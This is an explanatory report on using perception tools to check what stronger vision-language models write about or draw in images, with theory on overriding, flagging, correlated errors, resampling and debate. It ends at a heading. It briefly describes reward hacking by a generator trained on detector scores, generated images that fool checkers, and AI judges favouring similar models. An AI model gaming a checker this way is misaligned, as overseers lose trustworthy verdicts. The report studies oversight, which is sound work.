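# Perception tools as checks on stronger vision-language models

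## What perception tools do and how they check a claim

A vision-language model is a large neural network that takes in images and text together and produces text. People use these generalist models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and read receipts, and some of the models also make images from a written request. A perception tool does one visual job, such as finding objects, reading text, outlining regions or estimating distances. Since at least 2023, researchers have checked what generalist models write about an image by running perception tools on it. At that time, the tools were often more accurate than the models. It is much less clear whether the checking still works as oversight once the generalist is more accurate than the tools.

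The checks look for hallucinations, which are claims by a model that the image does not support. A claim is one statement that can be true or false on its own, such as "there are two dogs". *ReactBench* (2026) gives the usual division into hallucinated objects, attributes and relations. Causes vary more, even for the same error. In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a model that reports four propellers on a drone with eight. The model may be unable to count them, it may have accepted a wrong number in the question, or it may be able to count to eight but rely on the fact that drones usually have four.

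To tell these apart, Lu and colleagues built 300 test items in which the picture, the accompanying text and common knowledge each point to a different answer. In most of the 11 open models they tested, common knowledge overrode the picture more often than misleading text did. Larger models were much harder to mislead with text, but their reliance on common knowledge fell far less. The largest model had 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems. It still shows a kind of weakness that an outside check should cover.

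### What each tool returns

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with the coordinates of two opposite corners and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Older detectors recognize only a fixed list of classes. The one in *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (2022) scores every box against 96 classes. An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever a text query names. In *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (2022), one network encodes the query, another encodes the image, and the detector gives each object a box and a probability that the query applies to it. Searching by text query makes the detector usable as a checker, because nobody knows in advance which nouns a generalist model will write.

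A segmentation model returns masks, which mark the exact pixels that belong to an object. SAM 3, built at Meta by Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask, a box and a score for every match. It computes the score by multiplying the estimated probability that the object is in the picture at all by the estimated probability that this candidate is a match if it is. The wording of the query alone can reverse the verdict on a claim. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 works with a bare class name like "aeroplane" but returned no masks on any tested image when the name came inside "a photo of a ...".

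Optical character recognition, or OCR, converts text in an image into characters, usually in two steps. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one network outlines each line of text and a second decodes the line, as a strip 48 pixels high, into a string. The output is a set of outlines, strings and scores. A generalist model generates each piece of text based on what it has already written, so it can continue a line with plausible words that are not on the page. On a test for such invented text, the best version of PP-OCRv6 scored 93.2% correct, against 72.6% to 85.0% for four generalist models. Zhang and colleagues work at Baidu, which makes the tool, and wrote the test themselves, but they offer a plausible explanation, which is that the OCR system's output stays tied to the visual features of the strip.

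A depth model estimates a distance for every pixel. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) distinguishes metric depth, in real units such as metres, from relative depth, which preserves order and proportion but not absolute size. Metric depth is hard to get from one picture. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a blank wall, which could be one metre away or five. The paper evaluates 11 recent designs, some of them both with and without camera data, on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. The best got the distances badly wrong on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was off, so a depth model is more reliable for checking "the chair is nearer than the table" than "the chair is two metres away".

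### The confidence threshold

A detector returns many candidate boxes, most of them with low scores, so someone has to choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and discard every box that scores below it. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also loses more real objects.

A detector's confidence score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of being right, as Soon and Hsieh (2026) showed in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, which tested three open-vocabulary detectors on a standard set of everyday photographs. With identically worded queries, the average score from one of them, Grounding DINO, was 0.180 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 0.520 for objects larger than 96 by 96. Changing the query from a specific one such as "a dog" to "an object" lowered the average from 0.403 to 0.194 for the same objects in the same images.

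So no single threshold suits a whole picture. Soon and Hsieh had to lower it to 0.129 to find half of the small objects, while 0.476 was enough to find half of the large ones. At 0.3, the detector discards many small objects that it has located correctly, but a threshold low enough to keep them also lets through many false detections of large objects. Even the best possible choice of separate thresholds by size improved the combined measure of missed and false detections by only 0.001 for small objects, compared with 0.102 for large ones. When a detector is used as a checker, a missing box is therefore weak evidence that an object is absent, especially if the object is small.

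### One sentence, checked

Suppose a generalist model describes a street photograph with the sentence "Three people stand to the left of a red van marked 14B." No tool can test the whole sentence, so the first step is to split it into claims and match each one with a tool. A language model usually does this.

| Claim | Kind | Tool | Rule for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a van | Presence | Detector, query "van" | True if at least one box clears the threshold |
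| There are three people | Count | Detector, query "person" | True if exactly three boxes clear the threshold |
| The people are to the left of the van | Position | Boxes from both queries | True if the centre of each person's box lies left of the centre of the van's box |
| The van is red | Colour | Segmentation model, query "van" | True if most pixels inside the mask are red |
| The van is marked "14B" | Text | OCR | True if the string "14B" appears inside the van's box |

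Suppose the photograph is 1,000 pixels wide. The detector returns a van between pixels 560 and 930 with a score of 0.71, and four people, all left of pixel 500, with scores of 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.24. This confirms the van. At a threshold of 0.3, three people remain, which matches the claim. The tool rejects the claim at 0.5, where only two people remain, and at 0.2, where all four do. Whether the model counted correctly depends on what is in the fourth box. If it is a person far down the street, the model miscounted, and only the 0.2 threshold gives the right count. If it is a coat on a railing, the model was right and the 0.2 threshold penalises a correct answer.

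Simple arithmetic on the box coordinates can check the position claim, provided that "left" means the viewer's left and not the van's. If the model had written "in front of the van", the boxes would not be enough, and a depth model would have to compare distances.

Colour is hard to check because neither a box nor a mask records it. A mask does isolate the van's pixels, so a program can measure their colour, but a white van at sunset may come out red. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, had no tool for attributes and put such questions to a generalist model. If that model also wrote the sentence, it is judging its own claim in a separate question, and the check no longer comes from outside.

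The text claim is harder to check than it looks, because OCR may read "14B" as "148" and cause the checker to reject a true claim. OCR can make this kind of error even when its confidence score is high. In a sample output in PaddlePaddle's *General OCR Pipeline Tutorial*, the software reads the "10 minutes" on a boarding pass with a letter O in place of the zero, at a confidence of 0.96. The checker could accept near matches, but it would then also pass a model that had confused 14B with 148.

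One word is left over. None of these tools reports posture, so nothing tests whether the people "stand".

### Measuring the checker

Four quantities describe how well a check like this performs. If a generalist model makes 1,000 claims that the tools can test and 50 are false, the model error rate (e) is 5%. If the tool rejects 40 of the 50 false claims, its catch rate (β) is 80%. If it also rejects 95 of the 950 true claims, its false alarm rate (α) is 10%. Coverage is the share of all the model's claims that at least one available tool can test, which is five out of six for the van sentence.

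How to handle a disagreement is a separate decision. Overriding replaces the model's answer with the tool's whenever the two disagree. Flagging uses the disagreement only to withhold the claim or send it for further review. With the numbers above, overriding would correct 40 wrong claims but make 95 correct ones wrong, while flagging would send all 135 to a reviewer.

### Why use an outside check, and what is odd about this one

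A model that misjudged a picture once may well misjudge it again when asked to check itself. A perception tool is trained differently, usually on a narrower task, and a person can inspect what it returns. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) attached the detector's boxes to each corrected sentence so that a reader could look at the picture and see what the tool had counted. The tool also lacks the generalist model's language habits. A detector searching for "propeller" doesn't write sentences, so it won't produce "four" just because that word is common in sentences about drones.

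Each of these advantages is limited by shared errors, which are mistakes that the tool and the model make on the same cases and that the tool therefore cannot catch. Training is not fully separate when other models help prepare a tool's data. Carion and colleagues used language models to propose phrases for SAM 3's training data and to approve or reject its masks. The *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes how a generalist model was used to find difficult training examples for an earlier Baidu text reader. Even separately built tools can fail on the same images. Jiang and colleagues found that images on which at least six of their 11 depth designs failed made up 7.3% of the data but accounted for more than a third of the error of the six best designs.

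Tools have misleading habits of their own, too. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, placed a teddy bear in a snowy scene and asked SAM 3 for a "polar bear". It returned a confident mask of the teddy bear. Over 2,146 edited images SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of such misleading queries. When Liang and colleagues let the generalist model GPT-5.5 inspect the masks, the rate fell to 13.5%. (On the images with a swapped background it rose, from 7.9% to 12.0%, so the generalist was not better everywhere.)

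Oversight normally assumes that the overseer knows better, as a teacher does when marking a pupil's work. When a perception tool checks a stronger vision-language model, the overseer is weaker in most respects. The largest PP-OCRv6 has 34.5 million parameters, and one of the generalist models that Zhang and colleagues compared it with has about 6,800 times as many. A narrow tool can still beat a generalist at the tool's own task. Tools improve as well, but an installed checker stays the same until someone replaces it, while the model it checks may change several times. As the generalist improves, it makes fewer false claims, and a growing share of the disagreements may be the tool's own mistakes.

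### Photographs and generated images

In the van example, the photograph existed before the model described it, so the model could get the description wrong but could not influence the pixels that the tool examined. With generated images, a person asks for "three people to the left of a red van marked 14B", the model draws a picture, and the tools test whether the picture matches the request. The claims now come from the person's words, and a claim is false if the picture fails to satisfy that part of the request. Chen and colleagues use the same procedure for both cases, and formally little changes, since the same boxes and strings lead to the same verdicts.

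The model now determines what the tool looks at. A generator can produce things that the tool was never trained on, such as a van that merges with the kerb or lettering that OCR reads as "14B" and a person reads as scribble. The edited images of Liang and colleagues give some idea of how often such images can mislead a tool, since an image generator made the edits. When an edit changed what an object was made of, such as turning an airplane into an airplane-shaped cloud, SAM 3 accepted the misleading query ("real airplane") 66.3% of the time.

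Using the tool's verdicts as a score creates two further problems. The first is benchmark drift, in which a fixed automatic judge's scores may increasingly diverge from human judgment as it ranks newer generations of image models. The second arises if developers train the generator on the score. They then risk reward hacking, in which the model raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, the generator can score well with any image the detector accepts as a van, even if a person would not.

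## Theory: when a weaker checker can correct a stronger model

A tool that makes more mistakes than the model it checks can still improve the result. Whether it does depends on whether a disagreement overrides the model's answer or only flags it, and the consequences of these two choices differ more as the model gets better. The model's error rate e, the tool's catch rate β and its false alarm rate α are enough to show this.

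### Overriding the model

Take claims with two possible answers, such as "there is a van", where rejecting the claim amounts to asserting the opposite. After an override, the final answer is right in two cases. Either the model was right and the tool accepted the claim, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − α), or the model was wrong and the tool reversed it, which has probability eβ. Together:

accuracy after override = (1 − e)(1 − α) + eβ

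The model alone is right with probability 1 − e. Overriding adds eβ to that and takes away (1 − e)α, so it helps only if

e > α / (α + β)

With a catch rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, the threshold error rate is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A model that is wrong 30% of the time improves from 70% to 87% accuracy. A model that is wrong 5% of the time gets worse, from 95% to 89.5%, and one that is wrong 1% of the time drops from 99% to 89.9%. Accuracy stays just under 90% however good the model becomes, because the tool turns a tenth of the correct answers into wrong ones.

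There is a simpler way to see this. Someone who always overrides on yes/no claims ends up with the tool's answer every time, whether or not the model agreed. The formula is just the tool's own accuracy on the model's claims, so under this rule a tool that is less accurate than the model can only do harm. (Woodpecker, which rewrites a model's description to fit a detector's boxes, is an override of this kind.)

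Overriding the model works less well for counts and strings than for yes/no claims, because ruling out one answer doesn't determine the correct one. If the model counts three people and the tool counts five, both may be wrong. If only half of the rejected errors get a correct replacement, the gain is 0.4e and the threshold rises from 11% to 20%.

One solution is to override the model only when the tool is very confident. Suppose a strict setting catches 30% of the false claims but rejects only 0.5% of the true ones. The threshold falls to 1.6%, and the model with a 5% error rate now improves from 95% to 96%. A tool that is less accurate overall can therefore correct a better model on a small set of cases, if its confidence identifies those cases. Detector scores are poorly suited to this because they vary with the size of the object and the wording of the query.

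### Flagging a disagreement

Under flagging, true claims pass unreviewed with probability (1 − e)(1 − α) and false ones with probability e(1 − β), so

accuracy among passing claims = (1 − e)(1 − α) / [(1 − e)(1 − α) + e(1 − β)]

This is higher than the model's own accuracy whenever β exceeds α, meaning that true claims pass more often than false ones. The condition doesn't depend on the error rate e. In the running example, passing the check divides the odds that a claim is false by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, whatever the model's accuracy.

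| Model error rate | Model alone | After override | Claims that pass the flag | Claims flagged per 1,000 | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 87% | 91.3% | 310 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 95% | 89.5% | 98.8% | 135 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 99% | 89.9% | 99.8% | 107 | 12 |

The last column gives the number of true claims flagged for each false claim caught, (1 − e)α / eβ. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer reads 107 flagged claims to find 8 false ones. If the system withholds all flagged claims without review, it loses 99 true claims to stop those 8. A score that counts every rejection as a failure has the same problem, as with the growing false alarms in GenEval, a detector-based test of image generators.

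Most tools return a score as well as a verdict, so flagging everything the tool rejects is needlessly crude. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out the best policy for combining a noisy check that uses few resources with a reliable one that uses many. They assume at first that the noisy check's scores are calibrated, so that 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. The best policy then accepts answers scored above an upper cut-off, rejects those below a lower one and uses the reliable check for those in between.

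To see where the cut-offs come from, suppose that a review has a loss of 1, accepting a false claim has a loss of 50 and discarding a true one has a loss of 5. If a claim is true with probability p, the expected loss is 50(1 − p) for accepting it, 5p for discarding it and 1 for reviewing it. Accepting therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.98, discarding when p is below 0.2 and reviewing in between. Calibration alone does not make a check useful. A score that gives every claim the model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but does not help distinguish true claims from false ones. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also require sharpness, meaning that the scores often fall near 0 or 1.

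Calibration also goes out of date when the model changes. In the running example, a rejected claim is false 77% of the time when the model's error rate is 30%, but only 30% of the time at an error rate of 5% and 7% of the time at 1%, even though the tool and its verdict are the same. Cut-offs tuned on an old model will discard too many of a new model's true claims. Kiyani and colleagues have an algorithm that adjusts the cut-offs as it runs, partly by sending a few random claims to the more demanding check even when the simpler check's score looks decisive. It keeps both kinds of error near chosen limits without assuming anything about the model. They tested it on mathematics and puzzles, so it is not yet known how many reviews it would save with a detector.

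### The errors that remain

The table's weakest assumption is that β stays at 0.8 as the model improves. The relevant catch rate is for the errors the generalist still makes, which may be very different from the errors of the model first used to measure the tool.

Suppose an old model makes 300 false claims in 1,000, and the tool catches 240 of them. A new model makes only 50. If the improvement removed errors at random, the tool would still catch about 40 of the 50. But perhaps the new model mostly stopped making mistakes about large, well-lit objects, which the tool also detects well. The remaining errors involve small, half-hidden or ambiguous objects, and the tool catches only 5 of the 50. Its catch rate is now 10%, the same as its false alarm rate. It rejects 5 false claims and 95 true ones, which is what rejecting 100 claims at random would do on average. The claims that pass are 95%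 accurate, the same as without the check.

If the remaining errors instead come from habits of language, as with the drone's propellers, a detector does not share their cause and β may not fall. The old measurements can't show which will happen, so someone has to measure the catch rate again on the new model's errors. This gets harder as the errors become rarer. At an error rate of 1%, finding 100 false claims requires labelling about 10,000 claims.

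Agreement between tool and model is a misleading substitute for that measurement. In the example with 50 errors, tool and model are both right or both wrong on 86.5% of claims when β is 0.8, and on 90% when β is 0.1, even though the tool is useless at 0.1. Error consistency is a better measure. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two independent systems with the same accuracies would reach by chance, and divides by the largest possible excess over chance. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both systems err on exactly the same claims. In the example, it rises from 0.07 to 0.43 as β falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

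### How much a weaker judge can add

Overriding uses only the tool's answer. Weighing both answers can do better, if each comes with some indication of confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) states two conditions for this. Higher confidence must go with higher accuracy, and the two judges must make different mistakes.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied both conditions with pictures. They distorted 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, each at four levels of noise. 145 people and five image classifiers labelled the distorted images. The people rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the classifiers gave a probability for every category. A statistical model learned from labelled examples how much weight to give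 each judgment.

A person paired with a classifier often did better than two people or two classifiers, even when one member of the mixed pair was clearly less accurate than the other. This is because a person and a classifier make less similar errors. Their confidence scores had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the statistical model combining their answers had only their labels, and 74.8% when it also had both sets of confidence scores and a record of which categories each member tended to confuse.

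Across 320 comparisons, Steyvers and colleagues found that the mixed pair performed better only within a fairly narrow band where the two accuracies were close. A higher correlation narrows the band. Even with no correlation, a sufficiently less accurate judge helps less than a second judge of the better kind. This comparison is demanding for perception tools because the alternative to running a detector may be to ask a second generalist model.

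Their formula for the accuracy of a pair shows what correlation does to a weaker partner. Let d be the distance between a judge's average score for the right label and its average for wrong ones, in units of the noise in its scores. If the model has d_m, the tool has d_t, and ρ is the correlation between their scores, the formula rearranges to

d_pair² = d_m² + (d_t − ρ d_m)² / (1 − ρ²)

The second term is what the tool adds. It is never negative, so the best possible combination never does worse than the model alone, in contrast to overriding. Take a tool with 60% of the model's d. With uncorrelated scores, it raises d² by 36%. At a correlation of 0.4, the gain is about 5%, and at 0.6 it is zero. (Beyond 0.6 the formula gives a gain again, but only to someone who knows the correlation precisely enough to use the tool's score for cancelling shared noise. Accepting or rejecting a claim can't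 do that.)

People who see both answers are unlikely to weigh them this well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates what an AI system's advice adds to a person's own knowledge from the distortion caused by using the advice badly. One way to use it badly is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping sources as independent. If a detector and a model tend to fail on the same pictures, a reader who takes the detector's agreement as independent confirmation makes this mistake.

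### Are errors becoming more alike?

The best measurements of this come from language models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency to multiple-choice questions. Their measure, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. For yes/no claims without probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

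One study compared 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, by more than their accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Similarity also affected judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own (average correlation 0.84). Some of this correlation is legitimate, since better models tend to resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's,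 although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

This is direct evidence of a problem with self-checks and with checks by another generalist. It is only a warning about perception tools, because all the models in the study answered questions in text and a detector is built quite differently. However, a different design may not be enough. Goel and colleagues looked briefly at language models with an unusual architecture and found that it might not make errors more diverse.

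### Trying again until the checker accepts

A checker can also select among several attempts. The model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, which is then used as the output. For example, an image generator could draw new pictures until a detector finds the requested red van. This looks like a way to turn a mediocre model into an excellent one by using more computation.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed why this has a ceiling. If attempts at a task are independent, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first. More attempts make it likelier that something gets through, but they leave the share of correct answers among accepted ones where it was. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. In the notation used here, with s for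 the probability that the checker accepts any one attempt, the probability of ending with a correct answer after up to N attempts is

(1 − e)(1 − α)/s × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = (1 − e)(1 − α) + e(1 − β)

The first factor is the flag formula again. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time, success goes from 63% with one attempt to 83% with two and 89% with three, and it never gets past 91.3%. (With a single attempt the checker makes things worse than the unaided 70%, because a rejected answer counts as a failure and there is no second try.)

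Stroebl and colleagues' evidence comes from programming, where short tests are the checker instead of a perception tool. They had models write solutions to standard exercises, checked them with each exercise's original tests, and then used a much larger set of tests to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, this share was so large that they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

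Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes it risky to keep retrying after rejections. After several rejections, the task is probably hard, and wrong answers to hard tasks outnumber right ones. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with values measured for a small Llama model, which solved easy tasks in 87% of attempts and hard ones in 13%, and a checker that caught 75% of wrong programs. With these values, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. When they set the harm of accepting a wrong program at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even with free computation.

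The most important later result for oversight is that the tests' catch rate fell as the models improved. Iyengar compared 17 models on one of the same sets of exercises, with the tests held fixed. The share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early small model, to 31% for GPT-4o, so the catch rate fell from 98.5% to 69%. The 50-error example assumed this decline. The result is consistent with the earlier finding about weak models. A model that is right 10% of the time writes so many wrong programs that even if only 1.5% of them pass, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

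Checkers that return a score showed a milder problem. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, treated a small and a large Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 let through more of the large model's wrong answers than of the small one's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give. A detector also returns a score, so resetting its threshold for each new generalist may reverse some of its decline. An exact comparison between a claimed string and the OCR output is more like a pass/fail test and has no threshold to adjust.

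Adding more checkers helps only if they fail on different cases. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that combining many checkers gains up to 8.5% over the best single one, but each addition helps less because the checkers share biases on hard examples. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Going from one judge's verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct ones by only 3%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Extra votes raise the ceiling only if they raise the ratio of true to false acceptances.

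### Asking the model to show its evidence

So far, the checker has had to find the answer itself and compare it with the generalist's. Checking a location that the generalist supplies could be easier. For example, a small van in a crowded aerial photograph is much easier to confirm when someone points to it than to find unaided. If the generalist must give a location with every claim, a detector can examine an enlarged crop of that spot. This could raise the catch rate and lower the false alarm rate without changing the detector.

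*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) puts the general idea in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are quick to verify, so on these problems a judge who can only verify can still supervise a much more capable solver. For example, a weaker checker can verify the claim "there is a van" if the stronger model points to the van. Pointing is not enough to verify "there are exactly three people", because three correct locations do not rule out a fourth person.

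For such claims, Irving and colleagues have a second, equally capable model argue against the first. If the first model points to three people, the second wins by pointing to a fourth. The judge looks only where the models point. In theory, with longer exchanges and perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick computations can settle a much larger class of questions than it could by verifying single answers. The method depends on their central assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

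They tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, then each committed to a digit, one to the true digit and the other to a false one. They took turns revealing one bright pixel each, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. The debaters were played by a search program that tried thousands of continuations before each move, rather than by trained networks. The liar could try all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any of them worked. Even so, the honest side won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

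The setup gave the honest side several advantages:

- Neither debater could fake a pixel.
- One of the two was honest by design.
- The liar had to name its digit in advance. When the liar could change its story, honest wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.
- The judge was trained beforehand on true labels and did not change during the game.

Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not show the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. A detector has a similar limitation, because nothing it returns proves that an object is absent.

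The first advantage carries over to photographs but not to generated images, where the model being checked has made every pixel.

A larger difference is why the judge is weak. The digit judge was weak because it saw only six pixels, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". A detector has the whole picture but interprets it less well than the stronger model. The evidence that debate helps this kind of judge is thinner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises experiments with language models in which debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly, once the judge had all the information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues for a benefit in coding and abstract puzzles, where the judge does see the full task, but notes that earlier work with weak judges, including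 some on images, found smaller gains than the hidden-information experiments. Pointing to a location still seems promising for visual claims, because it changes what the tool has to examine and doesn't depend on persuasion.

### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

A weak overseer can also look effective without catching any of the errors that matter. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult exam questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On the factual questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. This suggests that people benefited from answering when they knew and accepting the model's answer when they didn't,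 rather than from cross-examining the model.

Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and defers to a model on the rest. The model is right on 70% of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they reach 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%, which is better than either alone. Now replace the model with one that is right 95% of the time, including on every question the person can answer. Together they reach 95%, the same as the model alone. The person's catch rate is zero, because all the remaining errors are on questions where the person defers. Recchia and colleagues conclude that the strategy fails as oversight once models become more capable, but they say only that it probably contributed to the 2022 result. They found no such pattern in the other half of that experiment, where people had too little time to read the story they were answering questions about.

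A set of perception tools follows this strategy automatically if it tests the claims it covers and accepts the rest without testing them. Suppose the tools cover 60% of a model's claims and catch 80% of the false ones among them. If errors are spread evenly across covered and uncovered claims, the tools catch 48% of all errors. Now suppose a better generalist makes only a fifth of its errors on covered claims, because the others concern posture, mood or what somebody is about to do. The tools then catch only 16% of its errors, though each tool's measured performance would be the same in both cases.

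Flagging also assumes that the final reviewer can tell which answer is right. Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this with 106 people, who judged GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and an invented language. The participants knew that most of the answers were right, and they had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of them also received advice from the model on what to look up. Their final accuracy was 74% without the advice and 73% with it, while the model's answers were right 75% of the time. After the research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, often because they had found nothing that contradicted it.

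The participants were lay people working on specialist questions, and deciding whether a box contains a person or a coat is easier. A reviewer of a flagged claim is also shown a contradiction, which the participants were not. But at a 1% error rate the model is right in 12 of every 13 disagreements, so a reviewer who learns this from experience has good reason to stop looking closely.

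## Experiments in which tools check written descriptions

If overriding a model just means replacing its answers with the tool's, then models of very different ability should be about equally accurate after the same tool corrects them. Woodpecker (Yin et al., 2023) is still the clearest test of this because it used one set of tools to correct four models, though none of those models is current.

### Woodpecker: four models, one final level

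Woodpecker works in five steps:

1. GPT-3.5, a language model that never sees the picture, lists the main objects in a description, such as "man" and "hat".
2. GPT-3.5 writes questions about them. Every object gets "Is there any hat in the image? How many are there?", and other questions depend on the sentence, such as "What color is the hat?"
3. The detector Grounding DINO answers the questions about presence and number. BLIP-2, a small question-answering model, handles colours, actions and positions.
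4. The system turns the answers into plain statements, such as "There is no hat".
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the description to fit the statements and adds the detector's boxes.

The main test was POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are in the photograph. The absent objects in the other half come from a random draw (the random setting), from the most common objects (popular), or from objects that usually appear alongside what the photograph shows (adversarial). Yin and colleagues used 50 images with six questions each. These are the results in the random setting, where recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms:

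| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.67% | 85.33% | 34.67% | 77.33% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.00% | 86.33% | 94.67% | 78.00% |
| Otter | 72.33% | 86.67% | 91.33% | 78.67% |
| LLaVA | 86.00% | 87.67% | 84.00% | 78.67% |

Correction narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 31 points to about two. Before correction, MiniGPT-4 answered no for most of the objects that were present, while mPLUG-Owl answered yes to nearly every question. After correction, both confirmed about 78% of the objects present (recall). The gap narrowed because all the models' corrected scores mostly reflect Grounding DINO's own performance at its default threshold.

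This helped LLaVA, the strongest of the four models, very little. Its false "yes" answers fell from 18 to 5, but the number of objects it missed rose from 24 to 32, so it answered only five more of the 300 questions correctly. A model that started at 90% would probably have lost accuracy. LLaVA gained more in the two harder settings (4 points in popular and 7 in adversarial), but still less than the other three models. It started well ahead in both settings and finished last, though the final differences are small enough to be chance.

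Part of the weaker models' gain may also have little to do with vision. Some of the models replied to questions with emojis or web addresses, and GPT-3.5, which was also given the question, could supply a proper answer.

### The tools on their own

*CutPaste&Find* (2025) measures the tools alone, without the generalist. It turns each POPE question into a statement that the object is present, which the tools then check. A small parser splits the statement into objects, attributes and relations. Grounding DINO searches the image for the objects, and BLIP-2 gives a probability that each attribute or relation holds.

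The system also has a library of labelled image crops. To check "red shirt", it compares the shirt in the photograph with stored crops of red shirts. Even correct matches often get only moderate similarity scores (a real wooden medicine cabinet scored 0.558), so the system divides each score by the highest similarity among the stored crops themselves.

On a 300-question sample, accuracy was between 93.67% and 95.67% across the three settings. On the full set of 9,000 questions, it was 86.80% in the random setting, 89.83% in the popular setting and 81.26% in the adversarial setting. The small sample therefore overstated accuracy by up to 13 points. Woodpecker's sample was equally small, which is a reason to distrust its exact scores, but not its finding that the four models converged. The library and POPE both draw on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, so the library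 may contain some of the test images.

These tools have much more trouble checking how objects relate to each other than checking whether they are present. *CutPaste&Find* reran Woodpecker with GPT-4o as the language model. Woodpecker got 90% to 93% of the sampled POPE questions right, but only 55.00% and 56.67% on two versions of R-Bench, a yes/no test about relations on which guessing gives about 50%. *CutPaste&Find*'s own system scored 79.00% and 72.33%. *RelCheck* (2026) attributes Woodpecker's weakness to its list of statements, which has no structured record of how objects relate to each other. Woodpecker does generate statements like "The cat is lying next to the dog", but it bases them on BLIP-2's answers, not on the positions of the boxes.

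The newer system sometimes failed because it could not check every part of a question. Given a question about trees without lights outside a strip mall, it confirmed the trees and the mall but could not tell decorated trees from bare ones. Given a question about whether two women were playing table tennis against each other, it confirmed the women, the table tennis and the playing, but could not test whether they were opponents. A strong generalist model's remaining errors may well be in claims of this kind, which the tools cover poorly.

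### Adding the detector's evidence to the model's own

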